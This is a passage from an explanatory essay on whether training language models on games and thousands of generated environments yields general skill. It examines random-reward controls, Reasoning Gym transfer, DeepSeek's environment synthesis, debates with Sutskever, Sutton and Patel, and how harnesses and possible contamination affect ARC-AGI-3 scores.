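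*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) replies to the first account, arguing that clipped updates under random rewards mainly affect how varied the model's outputs are and do not exploit information in the reward. It also notes that the technical report on Qwen2.5-Math acknowledges possible contamination. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) emphasises the prompt instead. In one experiment, OLMo-2 was trained on strings of random tokens, and a coin toss decided each reward. The results differed sharply depending on whether the string came with the instruction to solve a mathematics problem. The paper proposes that a prompt can elicit useful behaviour, which some of the random updates then happen to reinforce.

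All four game studies are open to this kind of doubt. None started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but ViGaL used a Qwen model of the same generation, and STRATAGEM and GlyphBench used only later Qwen models. Only SPIRAL also tested two Llama models, one of which gained 8.0 points and the other 2.0.

In the clearest control, Xie and colleagues repeated the Snake training with random moves marked as correct. The model's average on mathematics, geometry and block scenes was 49.4%, almost the same as the 49.1% before training. With the right labels, it was 62.3%, so this model's gain depended on rewarding correct moves. They note that their result may differ from the earlier one because the data and the starting model were different.

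Liu and colleagues had their model play against an opponent that moved at random, which they compare to training on spurious rewards. The model's performance collapsed. But a model that plays well still beats a random opponent more often than one that plays badly, so this reward contains information about the game. The experiment is better evidence for the value of a good opponent than for the effect of random rewards. GlyphBench has no random-reward control, though it does compare games with mathematics. Training on games gave a gain of 7.44 points and training on mathematics gave 6.25, so games helped more, but most of the gain did not require them.

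Even if a perfect random-reward control showed that correct rewards in a game were necessary, those rewards might only teach the model to use what it already knows. SPIRAL's results suggest this. In Pig Dice, a dice game not used in training, Qwen3-4B-Base won 0.2% of games against a Gemini model before training and 99.8% after it. But an instruction-tuned model with none of SPIRAL's training won 97.6%, so the gain is not strong evidence of transfer. The base model had probably been failing to respond properly to the game at all.

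The exam results may have a similar cause. STRATAGEM prompts the model to reason step by step and put its final answer in a box, using the same words for games and mathematics tests. A base model therefore practises the exam format while it plays. This would explain why base models gained eight to ten points from SPIRAL, while models that had already learned to follow instructions or to reason gained only one or two.

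One finding fits less well with elicitation. On one mathematics test, training on Snake helped more with expressions and coordinates, while training on Rotation helped more with angles and lengths. A general habit of answering properly should help with all of these topics equally, whichever game the model played. The difference suggests that each game also strengthened specific skills, either by teaching them or by making the model more likely to use skills it already had.

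If variety were teaching these models a general method, adding games should make a large difference. Three of the studies allow a comparison of average scores:

| Study | Before training | After one game | After all its games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues, two games | 49.1% | 62.6% (Rotation) | 63.1% |
| Liu and colleagues, three games | 34.0% | 43.4% (Kuhn Poker) | 44.5% |
| Feng and colleagues, three games | 36.9% | 45.9% (Kuhn Poker) | 47.2% |

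(Each study used its own set of tests, so only the figures within a row are comparable.)

In every case, training on one game produced nearly nine tenths of the gain or more. In the last row, most of the extra 1.3 points comes from three more correct answers in two mathematics competitions. Going from one game to three is a small increase in variety, and the regression networks switched to a general method only when trained on thousands of tasks. GlyphBench's 100 tasks would allow a better test, but its researchers trained on only one mixture of them, so their results cannot show whether ten tasks would have worked as well.

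## Training language models in thousands of generated environments

GlyphBench trained a small language model on 100 games and game-like tasks. AI companies use the same approach on a larger scale to prepare models for work, with tasks such as fixing software, searching the web and building spreadsheets. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Ilya Sutskever* (November 2025) that, from what he hears, all the companies have teams that just produce new environments for reinforcement learning. An environment consists of a task, tools the model can use and a program that scores the result. Developers hope that enough variety will make models good at work that no environment covered.

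Researchers call this environment scaling, but *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) points out that they use the term for different practices. Some collect more attempts at a fixed set of tasks, which for the agent that fetches coloured objects would mean more rounds of fetching. Some add tasks under the same rules, such as fetching more kinds of object. Others build new worlds with different rules, such as rooms with locks and keys. A count of environments doesn't show which of these a developer has done.

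### From a task to an automatic score

The Chinese company DeepSeek describes one way of building such environments in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), its report on a language model of that name. People choose a category of task, such as planning a trip, and an AI agent does the rest:

1. It gathers data, for example on hotels and restaurants, and stores them in a database.
2. It writes the tools that the model will use. The trip-planning environment has 15, which do things like list a city's hotels or submit the finished plan.
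3. It writes an easy task, a program that solves the task and a program that checks the solution. The solving program can get at the data only through the tools, so the task must be possible for a model with the same tools. If the check fails, the agent revises the programs until they agree.
4. It makes the task harder in steps, updating both programs and adding tools if necessary.

In the report's example, a user wants a three-day trip from Hangzhou without repeating any city, hotel, restaurant or attraction. The requirements for the second day depend on the price of the hotel room. If the room costs 800 yuan or more, the two restaurants must cost less than 350 yuan in total and each have a rating of at least 4.0, and the attraction ticket must cost less than 120 yuan. If the room costs between 500 and 800 yuan, only one restaurant needs that rating, and the ticket can cost up to 180 yuan.

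Suppose the model picks a room for 850 yuan, a ticket for 110, and two restaurants that cost 330 in total and are rated 4.2 and 3.9. The checking program rejects the plan because of the 3.9 rating. Switching to a 620-yuan room in the same city would make the second day valid with no other change. A program can do the scoring because checking a plan is easy, even though finding a good one among so many combinations is hard.

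As in GlyphBench, the algorithm reinforces attempts that score above the average for their task, so the model learns nothing from a task it always fails. DeepSeek therefore kept only tasks its model had solved at least once in 100 attempts, much as XLand's filter removed games that were too hard. This left 1,827 environments with 4,417 tasks. The tasks were still difficult. In a random sample of 50, the DeepSeek model that had built them solved 12% on the first attempt, and OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 62%.

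### From one kind of puzzle to another

Reasoning Gym, the puzzle collection that served as GlyphBench's main test, is also a set of training environments. Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025), in *REASONING GYM*, used its more than 100 puzzle generators to study transfer within and between categories. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small language model, on several kinds of puzzle from one category and tested it on another kind from the same category. Its accuracy rose in all five categories they tried:

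- algebra, from 5.0% to 16.7%
- algorithms, from 52.3% to 59.7%
- arithmetic, from 89.7% to 96.0%
- cognition, which includes spatial puzzles, from 40.3% to 42.3%
- games, from 0% to 3.3%.

They suggest the games result shows that training can create entirely new reasoning abilities. But each test consisted of 50 problems run three times, so 3.3% is about five correct answers in 150 attempts.

They then trained a separate copy of the model on each of four categories and tested each copy on other categories. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, with a dash where they report no result.

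| Test | Before | After algebra | After algorithms | After logic | After games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 23.8 | – | 52.9 | – | 45.6 |
| Algorithms | 13.5 | 20.7 | – | 16.4 | – |
| ARC puzzles | 6.5 | 4.2 | – | – | 4.3 |
| Arithmetic | 29.6 | 46.1 | 45.2 | – | – |
| Cognition | 11.6 | – | – | 24.9 | 24.7 |
| Games | 8.4 | 9.2 | – | 7.6 | – |
| Geometry | 0.8 | – | 23.2 | – | 6.8 |
| Graphs | 19.8 | – | – | 28.9 | 22.5 |

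Accuracy rose in 13 of the 16 comparisons, often by a lot, and Stojanovski and colleagues regard this as strong evidence that the training develops transferable reasoning. But some of the gains are suspiciously large. Training on games almost doubled the algebra score, although the model made little progress at the games themselves. If it had learned a reasoning skill from the games, that skill would probably have helped it with them too.

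The model may instead have learned to format its answers correctly, as the base models in the SPIRAL experiments probably did. A correct answer earned a reward of 1 and correct formatting earned 0.2, and rewards rose sharply at the start of training as the model learned the format. The test scores count only correct answers, but a checking program may reject a correct answer in the wrong format. Formatting can't explain everything, though, because training on algorithms improved geometry by 22.3 points, training on games improved it by only 6.0, and both results on ARC puzzles got worse.

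Stojanovski and colleagues also trained two models, a Llama and a Qwen, on Reasoning Gym's mathematical puzzles and tested them on standard collections of mathematics problems. On GSM8K, which consists of school word problems, both models gained half a point, well within the margin of error. On the harder MATH collection, the Llama model gained 1.1 points, which could also be chance, and the Qwen model gained 9.7, the only clear improvement. The Qwen model is from the same family as the model that improved on a subset of MATH when its rewards were random, so its gain may reflect ability it already had.

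### DeepSeek's test on unfamiliar tools

DeepSeek tested whether training on its synthesised environments helped with tasks outside them. It took a copy of V3.2 that had not yet had reinforcement learning, trained it only on the synthesised tasks with its long written reasoning switched off, and then tested it on three benchmarks. In τ²-bench, a model deals with simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a telephone company. In MCP-Mark and MCP-Universe, it operates real services, such as the software-sharing site GitHub, through a standard interface.

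The copy improved substantially on all three benchmarks. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, an earlier model whose reinforcement learning had covered only search and coding, did no better than the copy had before training. DeepSeek says the benchmarks' environments and tools did not appear in its reinforcement learning, so the improvement is transfer to new tools.

The extent of the transfer is harder to judge. XLand's generator had a fixed list of relations and objects, so researchers could say exactly what it could not produce. An agent that writes its own programs has no such list and could easily have built something like an airline's booking system. The result therefore belongs somewhere between levels two and three of the four-level scale. The skill that transferred may be fairly specific, such as calling unfamiliar functions in a sensible order and keeping track of what they return.

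The comparison with the earlier model doesn't isolate the effect of the environments either, because the two models may have differed in other ways. DeepSeek also used all its synthesised environments together, so the experiment can't show whether 1,827 were better than 100. Even after the rest of its training, and with reasoning switched on, V3.2 completed only 46% of the tasks in MCP-Universe and 38% in MCP-Mark.

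### More environments, or better ones

*Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) reports that agents trained in a single domain improved greatly there but often did worse in others. To test whether more environments would solve this problem, researchers have to vary the number of environments while keeping the amount of training the same. Otherwise, the model might improve just because it was trained more.

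*A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) reports the closest published test. The researchers trained one copy of Qwen3-8B Base on 20,000 problems from a single environment, induction, and another on 20,000 problems spread over four environments. Induction normally means writing a program that fits given examples of inputs and outputs. The other three environments were deduction (predicting a program's output), abduction (finding an input that gives a certain output) and fuzzing (looking for inputs that make a program fail). Although all four environments involved code, the copy trained on all of them did better on two sets of mathematics problems, MATH-500 and the 2024 AIME.

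This supports the idea that variety helps even when the total amount of practice is fixed. But induction was the only environment tested on its own. Deduction, which means predicting what a program will output, requires careful step-by-step calculation, much like mathematics, so training on deduction alone might have produced the same gain. To rule this out, the researchers would have to train a separate copy on each of the four environments. Comparing one environment with four also provides little evidence about what happens with thousands.

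*EnvFactory* (2026) compares training in 50, 75 and 85 environments where models practise using software tools. For all three sizes of model, performance on a separate test of tool use rose with the number of environments. *EnvFactory* describes the returns as diminishing because the step from 50 to 75 helped more than the step from 75 to 85. But the first step added 25 environments and the second only 10, so the second gain should be smaller even if each new environment helped equally. The larger sets probably also contained more tasks, so some of the improvement may have come from extra practice.

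*Envs-FORGE* (2026) kept the number of environments at 100 and varied how they were made. On a test of command-line tasks, the model scored 40.0% before training, 46.8% after training with the best fixed recipe for making environments, and 49.2% with the new method. The choice of environments therefore affected the result, but an existing recipe produced about three quarters of the gain. None of these three studies used more than 100 environments, so the effect of using thousands can only be extrapolated from them.

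### A GPT-3 moment for reinforcement learning

In *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) predict that training in thousands of diverse environments will produce models that adapt quickly to entirely new tasks. They wrote the essay for Mechanize, a company that builds training environments and so has a commercial interest in the prediction. Before GPT-3, developers usually had to fine-tune a language model for each task. GPT-3 was trained on so much varied text that it could do many tasks after seeing a few examples. Barnett and colleagues think reinforcement learning is still at the pre-GPT-3 stage, in which models train on a few narrow environments and fail outside them.

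Barnett and colleagues also estimate how much practice this would take, measured by how long people would need to do the same tasks. DeepSeek-R1, an earlier reasoning model, trained on about 600,000 mathematics problems. At five minutes each, these would take a person 50,000 hours, or nearly six years without a break. To match the scale of the largest pretraining runs, reinforcement learning would need about 1,000 times as much computation, and therefore about 6,000 years of tasks. Since nobody knows how often a model can usefully repeat a task, they give 10,000 years as the likely order of magnitude.

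No company could write that many tasks by hand. One proposed solution is "replication training", in which a model receives a detailed description of an existing program and has to build a copy that behaves identically. The internet has plenty of software to copy, and each copy can be scored automatically by comparing its behaviour with the original's. Proponents acknowledge that good tests would still take a lot of engineering work and that few programmers spend their days copying software exactly.

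DeepSeek-V3.2 trained in thousands of environments, but its results hardly test the prediction. It used about 85,000 tasks across all categories, including search and coding. Even if each task took a person an hour, which is a generous guess for many of them, that is less than ten years of nonstop work, so a jump that needs 10,000 years of practice would not yet have appeared.

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) doubts the comparison with pretraining. In pretraining, a model's errors fell predictably as developers increased computation over several orders of magnitude. No comparable public trend exists for reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Patel cites an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that a gain of one GPT generation would require about a million times as much reinforcement learning, far more than the thousandfold increase that Barnett and colleagues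 envision.

Ord's estimate draws on OpenAI's published results for its early reasoning models, so it applies to more training of the existing kind. Barnett and colleagues predict that a different kind, with much more variety, will work better. The regression experiments give their idea some support, because those networks switched from memorising to a general method when the number of training tasks reached a certain threshold. But those tasks differed only in a few coefficients, so we can't use that threshold to estimate where one for office work would lie, or whether there is one.

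### The student who practises less

Models do very well on tests but make mistakes that seem absurd for something so capable. A model asked to fix a bug may introduce a second one and then, when told about the second, bring back the first. Sutskever told Patel he thinks the problem lies in how models learn. One possible cause is that companies choose training environments that resemble well-known tests, which raises the test scores without making the model equally good at other things.

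Sutskever compared two students of competitive programming. The first practises for 10,000 hours, solves every available problem and memorises every technique. The second practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Patel and Sutskever agreed that the second would have the better career. Sutskever said models resemble the first student but are even more extreme, because developers collect every contest problem and then generate more.

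This is close to Chollet's distinction between skill and the efficiency of acquiring it. But the second student's 100 hours came on top of a lifetime of other learning. When Patel asked what would correspond to that earlier learning, Sutskever replied that the second student just has "it", which doesn't explain the difference. Patel then suggested that pretraining might already supply the 10,000 hours, but Sutskever did not think pretraining had a human equivalent. Later in the interview, he argued more convincingly that evolution might have prepared people to see and walk, but is unlikely to have prepared them to do mathematics or write code, which nobody did until recently. If people still learn these quickly and reliably, they probably have a better way of learning in general, not just useful built-in knowledge.

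The losses after training in one domain fit the comparison with the first student. But companies plan to train their models in thousands of subjects, and a student who had practised that widely might develop much of the second student's judgement. Patel put two options to Sutskever. Developers could keep adding environments until they cover good judgement as well as contest problems, or they could look for a method that lets a model learn from one environment and improve at something else. The existing experiments don't show that adding environments must fail.

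In September 2025, Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, gave Patel a more fundamental reason for doubt. He argued that gradient descent adjusts a network until it solves the problems it has seen. If several solutions would do that, nothing in the method favors the ones that also work on new problems. In his view, when a model does generalize well, it is because researchers tried different designs and data until they found some that worked.

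The regression networks are a counterexample to the strongest version of this claim, because ordinary training led them to a general method even though memorising would have worked slightly better in training. Sutton could reply that researchers chose the network and the range of tasks, and in later regression experiments the networks did fail outside their training region when that region was too narrow. The evidence supports him insofar as good generalization depends on people's choices, but it does not support his claim that gradient descent contributes nothing to it.

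Patel objected that language models had progressed from simple sums to olympiad mathematics, and that coding models were choosing better designs among many that would work. Sutton answered that nobody knows what was in these models' training data, so their success can't show that they generalize. That is a fair point about any single success, and it is why tests on unfamiliar tools are more informative than scores on well-known exams. But it also makes his position hard to refute with evidence from any large language model.

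### Whether broad drilling would be enough

Patel argues in his essay that if models will soon learn on the job as people do, without rehearsing every program they may ever need, then training them in advance to use a web browser or Excel is pointless. If they won't, he says, general intelligence is not close. He thinks the companies' behaviour shows that they expect their models to keep generalizing poorly.

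That inference is weaker than it looks, because a company that expected a better learner in three years would still want a product that could use Excel now. Patel also considers the objection that teaching a skill once, during training, is more efficient than having every copy of a model learn it separately. He accepts this for common tools, but argues that most jobs depend heavily on skills specific to one company or even one day. His example is a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher told her this would be easy to train for. Patel replies that it isn't worth building a training process for the way one laboratory prepares its slides, and then another for the next small task.

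Suppose it costs $1 million to build the environments for a skill and train a model in them. If a million businesses use the skill, the cost is $1 each, but if only one laboratory needs it, that laboratory pays the full $1 million. Training a model on many separate skills could therefore be very valuable for work that many employers share, even if the model never becomes good at learning new ones. A customer who needs a correct spreadsheet has no reason to care whether the model generalized or had practised on thousands of similar spreadsheets.

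The methods compared in *Envs-FORGE* each produced 100 working environments from fewer than 3 million tokens of generated text. That is less than 30,000 tokens per environment, or about the length of a novella. If environments take so little text to generate, developers could build them for quite specialised tasks, as long as a program can check the results. Building one for the macrophage task is harder because someone who knows the slides has to supply the right answers.

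Sutton also objects to synthetic data in principle. In a later interview, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he calls it "a big mistake" because the world is vastly more complex than any simulation and a model will always encounter something its designers left out. Javed, his former student and now business partner, adds that people still have to decide which data are worth generating. DeepSeek has automated much of this work, but people still chose the task categories.

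The interviewer, Sonya Huang, mentioned the newer self-driving car companies, many of which trained their systems mainly in simulation and then adjusted them to real roads. Javed answered that engineers had to keep finding and correcting the simulator's mistakes, and that an agent should learn its own model of the world instead. This is a good argument that the cars are not general learners, but it also implies that simulation can produce something useful with enough human correction.

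Patel's dilemma thus leaves out a third possibility, in which models never learn on the job as people do, but developers can retrain them cheaply enough for the models to do much of the work anyway. Whether this is feasible depends on how much of the work is the same across employers or easy for a program to check, which none of these experiments measured.

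## Testing systems on games they have never seen

A model trained in thousands of environments may do well on a new task because it learns quickly or because it has already practised something similar. Researchers can tell which by giving the model a game whose rules it could not have learned in advance and measuring how much it has to play before it does well. DeepMind tested AdA this way, but the hidden rules came from the same generator as the training tasks.

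In 2026, Julian Togelius, the NYU computer scientist who had called SIMA 2 an interesting result, proposed a much harder test with his colleagues. A system would have to win the top 100 games on Steam, a large computer game store, or Apple's iOS App Store. It could not have trained on any of them and would get about as much time as a person needs. Customers would in effect choose the games, so researchers could not favour those that suit their methods.

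### What a fair test has to control

The condition about training is hard to enforce. A language model may know a popular game from guides and videos without having played it, as with SIMA 2 in Minecraft. Choosing a recent game only partly solves the problem. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that its model GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomised daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, which came out after the model's knowledge cutoff. But the game is a sequel, and a model that has read about the original may already know much of what it needs.

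Testers also have to give people and machines the same amount of practice, and the result depends on how they measure practice. If they measure it in seconds, a slow model may lose before it has worked out the rules. If they pause the game while the model thinks and count moves instead, they don't penalise slow models, but a move that takes a model an hour counts the same as one that takes a person a second.

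Scores also depend on the harness, the software that supplies a model's observations, memory and tools. Creus Castanyer and colleagues measured its effect by giving GPT-5.6 Sol three versions of Craftax, a survival game in which the player explores nine floors and gathers resources. Sol earned 11.4% of the maximum reward when it saw a grid of characters with a legend, 3.7% when it saw screen images and 0.3% when it read the game's original text descriptions. A tester who used only the text descriptions might have concluded that Sol could not play the game.

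Memory also mattered. A basic harness gave Sol the instructions and the history of the game at each turn, and Sol's score levelled off near 11% however much it reasoned. A second harness kept a short, regularly updated record of plans, landmarks and recent moves, and added advice for the current floor. With that harness, Sol averaged 15.8% over five games at its highest reasoning effort. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, reached 51.4% with the same harness, but the researchers ran it only once.

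The gap between Sol and Astra is large enough that it probably reflects a real difference in ability. However, neither score shows how well a model learns an unfamiliar game. Craftax has been public since 2024, so its rules and code may have been in the training data. The better harness also gives advice that a newcomer would not have.

### A hundred games from the app charts

Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *AI GAMESTORE*, built a smaller test from the same two stores that Togelius and his colleagues had in mind. They argue that the games people invent and enjoy together require nearly every human ability, because many are simplified versions of real activities such as planning, trading or deceiving an opponent. They also claim that games exist to prepare people for life. Lillard's review of pretend play suggests that this second claim is harder to establish, but the test depends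 only on the first.

The team started with 7,500 games and kept those with at least 10,000 reviews and an average rating above 4.5 out of 5. A language model then picked the 100 that people could play within minutes and a program could score. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a simplified version of each. People played these versions and asked for changes until the games were playable and resembled the originals. The whole process took about half an hour per game.

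Rebuilding the games avoided licensing problems and meant that no model had seen these exact versions. The researchers also kept 90 of the 100 games private. But the models could still be familiar with the kind of game, such as matching puzzles, and they received a description of each game and its controls. The test therefore controls for exposure to particular games better than for exposure to kinds of game. The selection left out long games and those that need specialised knowledge, so the 100 games cover a narrower range than the charts they came from.

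The researchers recruited 106 people, who each played ten games for two minutes per game. Seven models got the same two minutes of game time. Because the models respond too slowly to play in real time, the harness paused the game every second and gave the model recent screenshots and its own notes, and the model returned its moves for the next second. Most models took more than 20 minutes to finish a game, so they had far more time than people did to choose their moves.

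GPT-5.2 did best, scoring 8.5 on a scale where the median human player scores 100, although the differences among the top six models were not statistically significant. Ying and colleagues say in their abstract that the best models achieved less than 10% of the human average on most games, but their detailed results vary more. Models made some progress on about two thirds of the games, usually reaching 10–30% of the human median and occasionally beating it. They scored less than 1% on the rest.

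The overall score is low partly because it is a geometric mean, which gives failures a lot of weight. Suppose a model scores 25 on each of 65 games and fails completely on the other 35. The researchers count any score below 1 as 1, so the ordinary average is 16.6, but the geometric mean is about 8. If they had counted failures as 0.1 instead, the geometric mean would be below 4. The numbers of partial successes and complete failures are therefore more informative than the overall score.

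The models were weakest at games that the researchers rated as demanding memory, planning or world-model learning (discovering hidden rules through play). They did about equally badly on games that needed no quick timing, so slow reactions don't seem to explain the results. Scores also fell as games required more abilities at once. Since one game may require both memory and planning, the ratings cannot fully separate these weaknesses.

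All seven models date from 2025. Newer models have since made rapid progress on a benchmark whose games come with no description at all.

### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) presents a benchmark of games that a small in-house studio designed to be unlike any existing game. Chollet co-founded the organisation, and the benchmark is based on his definition of intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency.

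Each game takes place on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell. Nothing happens between moves, so quick reactions don't help. The prompt tells a model that it is playing a game and that its goal is to win, but not how to win or what the keys do.

A game might have one key that moves a blue block to the right. The block cannot cross a grey line until it has touched a red cell, and the level ends when the block reaches the far corner. The player has to discover these rules by moving around. The first level of each game is easy and serves as a tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

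The designers tried to limit the knowledge that players could bring to the games. Players need only a basic grasp of objects, geometry, simple physics and the idea that some things pursue goals. The games contain no letters, numbers or familiar pictures, and don't rely on conventions such as green for "go". To check that two games were different enough, the team asked whether a single program that solved both could be at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined. If so, the games were probably too similar.

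The benchmark has 135 games. The 25 public ones demonstrate the format. The foundation uses another 55, which are semi-private, to test companies' models over the internet, and reserves the last 55 for a competition. The private games are harder than the public ones and mostly work differently, so practice on the public games should help less than it would on an ordinary benchmark.

Ten members of the public tried each candidate game, and the foundation considered only games that at least two of them completed. Its statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that some people can solve each one, not that a typical person can solve them all. OpenAI estimates from the foundation's records that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

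### Scoring by efficiency

A player's score depends on how many moves it needs. For each level, the foundation takes roughly the median number of moves, h, among the people who completed it on their first encounter with the game. An agent that completes the level in a moves scores

(h ÷ a)².

An agent that needs twice as many moves as the human baseline therefore scores 25%. One that needs ten times as many would score 1%, but the foundation stops an agent after five times the baseline number of moves. An agent that beats the baseline on a level can earn a small bonus, but the score for a game cannot exceed 100%.

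Later levels carry more weight. In a game with five levels, the first counts once, the second twice and so on, for a total of 15. Suppose the baseline is 20 moves on every level. An agent finishes the first level in 20 moves, the second in 40 and the third in 100, then gets stuck. Its level scores are 1, 0.25 and 0.04, so its score for the game is

(1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.04) ÷ 15 = 10.8%.

Completing three of the five levels at human pace would have earned 40%. A low score can therefore mean that an agent made little progress or progressed inefficiently.

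Counting moves measures how much experience an agent needs during the test, which is one part of Chollet's definition, but it leaves out all earlier training. The human players also had some relevant practice, since they typically tried about nine games in a 90-minute session and could learn how such games tend to work.

### From 0.5% to 62.7%

When the foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 led with 0.50%, according to the April version of the *ARC-AGI-3* paper. If every game had five levels, a model could get about that score by completing only the first level of four of the 55 semi-private games at human pace. Two later models scored 0.43% and 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*.

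GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in July, and ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported a score of 30.16% for Opus 5 on 24 July. The testers had time to run Opus 5 at only one reasoning effort level, which was not its highest. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, Opus 5 wrote some tasks in algebraic notation and derived equations for reflections, which the researchers had not seen a model do before.

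GPT-6 Astra then scored 62.7% in September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra also invented a shorthand for its notes. In one game it wrote "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", recording the turn, its position, that it was carrying nothing, and the direction it faced. In others it listed what the controls did and its planned moves in order. These notes are good evidence that it was working out how each game behaved, though they don't show where it had learned to do so.

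These scores all come from the semi-private games. With a different harness, which preserves more of the model's reasoning, Astra scored 99.9%. It also used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels and, on average, about half as many. (The last two figures come from a run at maximum reasoning effort, which scored 98.6%.)

The foundation had expected that even models able to solve the games would need much more exploration than people. This was true of systems that search by brute force, but the newest models tend either to miss how a game works or to play it about as efficiently as people do. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, ARC Prize president Greg Kamradt described the result as "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark".

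### What the two harnesses measure

OpenAI had already complained about the official harness in July. The harness discarded a model's private reasoning after every move and kept only the record of moves and the model's brief visible notes. When the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest part. For example, Sol had a record of moving left twenty moves earlier, but not of the theory it had been testing.

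OpenAI changed one setting to keep Sol's private reasoning and another to replace the oldest material with a summary instead of deleting it, which OpenAI calls compaction. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI has an interest in high scores for its own model, but its argument for the changes is sound. The company trains its models to work with both features and uses them in its products, and a person solving a puzzle remembers why they made their earlier moves.

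ARC Prize now reports results from two harnesses. The Standard harness, which gave the 62.7%, is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses the memory features that the model's developer designed, which for OpenAI's models are retained reasoning and compaction. The table shows ARC Prize's results for Astra on the semi-private games.

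| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored higher with the Provider Adapter and no extra reasoning than with the Standard harness at maximum effort. With the Standard harness, it scored twice as high with no extra reasoning as at low effort. One possible explanation is that a model with no private reasoning does more of its thinking in its visible reply, which the Standard harness keeps.

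TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many news reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. Measured the same way, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra 62.7%. But the headline gives the harness too much credit. Sol scored only 38.3% with the same two memory features, even though it was playing the easier public games. The features may have been necessary for Astra's near-perfect score, but they were not enough to produce it with a weaker model.

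A harness can also contain the solution to a game, or at least a strategy for finding it. Researchers at Duke University developed one while working with three of the public games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game outside those three, but left it at 0% on another. The foundation concluded that such harnesses reflect the skill of the people who build them and don't reliably work on new games.

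According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet rejected harnesses made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but accepted general settings that all users of a company's models can turn on. This distinction is reasonable, since a memory of past reasoning contains no information about any particular game. By Chollet's criterion, 99.9% is a fair measure of what Astra can do. The Standard score is still better for comparing Astra with Opus 5, whose 30.16% was achieved without features designed by its own developer.

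Neither score reflects cost. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 per game if Astra played each of the 55 games once. The foundation paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted, not counting bonuses.

### What the models may have seen before

Keeping the games private prevents developers from training on the test, but not from training on similar games. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper says this probably happened, by accident or on purpose, with the two earlier ARC benchmarks, which consist of coloured-grid puzzles. Developers can have a model invent such puzzles, solve them and train on the solutions that a program accepts. After millions of puzzles, the model will have practised on something similar to almost any test puzzle, even a private one. Chollet warned about this dense coverage in 2019.

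The paper's evidence comes from a test of Google's Gemini 3. The model received a puzzle as grids of numbers and, in its reasoning, called 3 green and 6 magenta. ARC puzzles use those colours for those numbers, but the prompt mentioned neither the colours nor ARC, so Gemini 3 must have seen a good deal of ARC material in training. It could have learned the colours from published ARC puzzles and discussions of them, so its use of the colours doesn't show how much this exposure raised its score.

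The same method could work for ARC-AGI-3. The public games show the format, and AI GameStore needed only half an hour to make a playable game with a language model's help. Companies already build training environments in large numbers, so the leading models have very likely trained on small puzzle games. The foundation says it will discount gains from direct preparation "to the extent possible", but its post on Astra doesn't say which games the model had trained on. There is also a small risk that the semi-private games will leak, because testing a model means sending them to its developer's servers.

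Exposure to the actual games can make a score meaningless. The foundation released a program that gets 100% on the public set by replaying human moves. *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* (Bedi, 2026) describes a less extreme case from the software company Agno. An agent based on GPT-5.6 won all 183 levels of the public games. Gemini 3.7 Flash then scored 96.42% using manuals that GPT-5.6 had written. The second score shows that a model can use good instructions, but the benchmark is meant to test whether a model can play without any.

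Astra's results on private games can't come from a manual of this kind unless the games leaked. But how much generality they show depends on how Astra was trained. If it had practised on thousands of generated games in the same style, its success would be close to level two of the four-level scale, like the XLand agent's success on held-out games. If it had practised on nothing similar, its success would be at level three, and much more impressive than the XLand agent's improvised ramp. The designers tried to make each private game different, which favours the second interpretation, but only details of the training data could show which is correct.

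### Learning new games and general intelligence

In either case, the results contradict the claim that language models cannot learn unfamiliar games. Togelius and his colleagues had argued that these models almost always fail at games they have not seen, and the first ARC-AGI-3 scores were consistent with this. Six months after the release, a model was learning games without instructions in fewer moves than most of the people who completed them. Even with the less favourable harness, it scored higher on the private games than the 48% that OpenAI estimated an average person would score on the easier public games.

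Togelius and his colleagues proposed a much broader test than ARC-AGI-3, though. Its games might involve fast reactions, a three-dimensional view, weeks of play or human opponents, none of which ARC-AGI-3 has. A model that can work out the rules of a grid game in a few dozen moves may still be unable to win a shooting game at normal speed.

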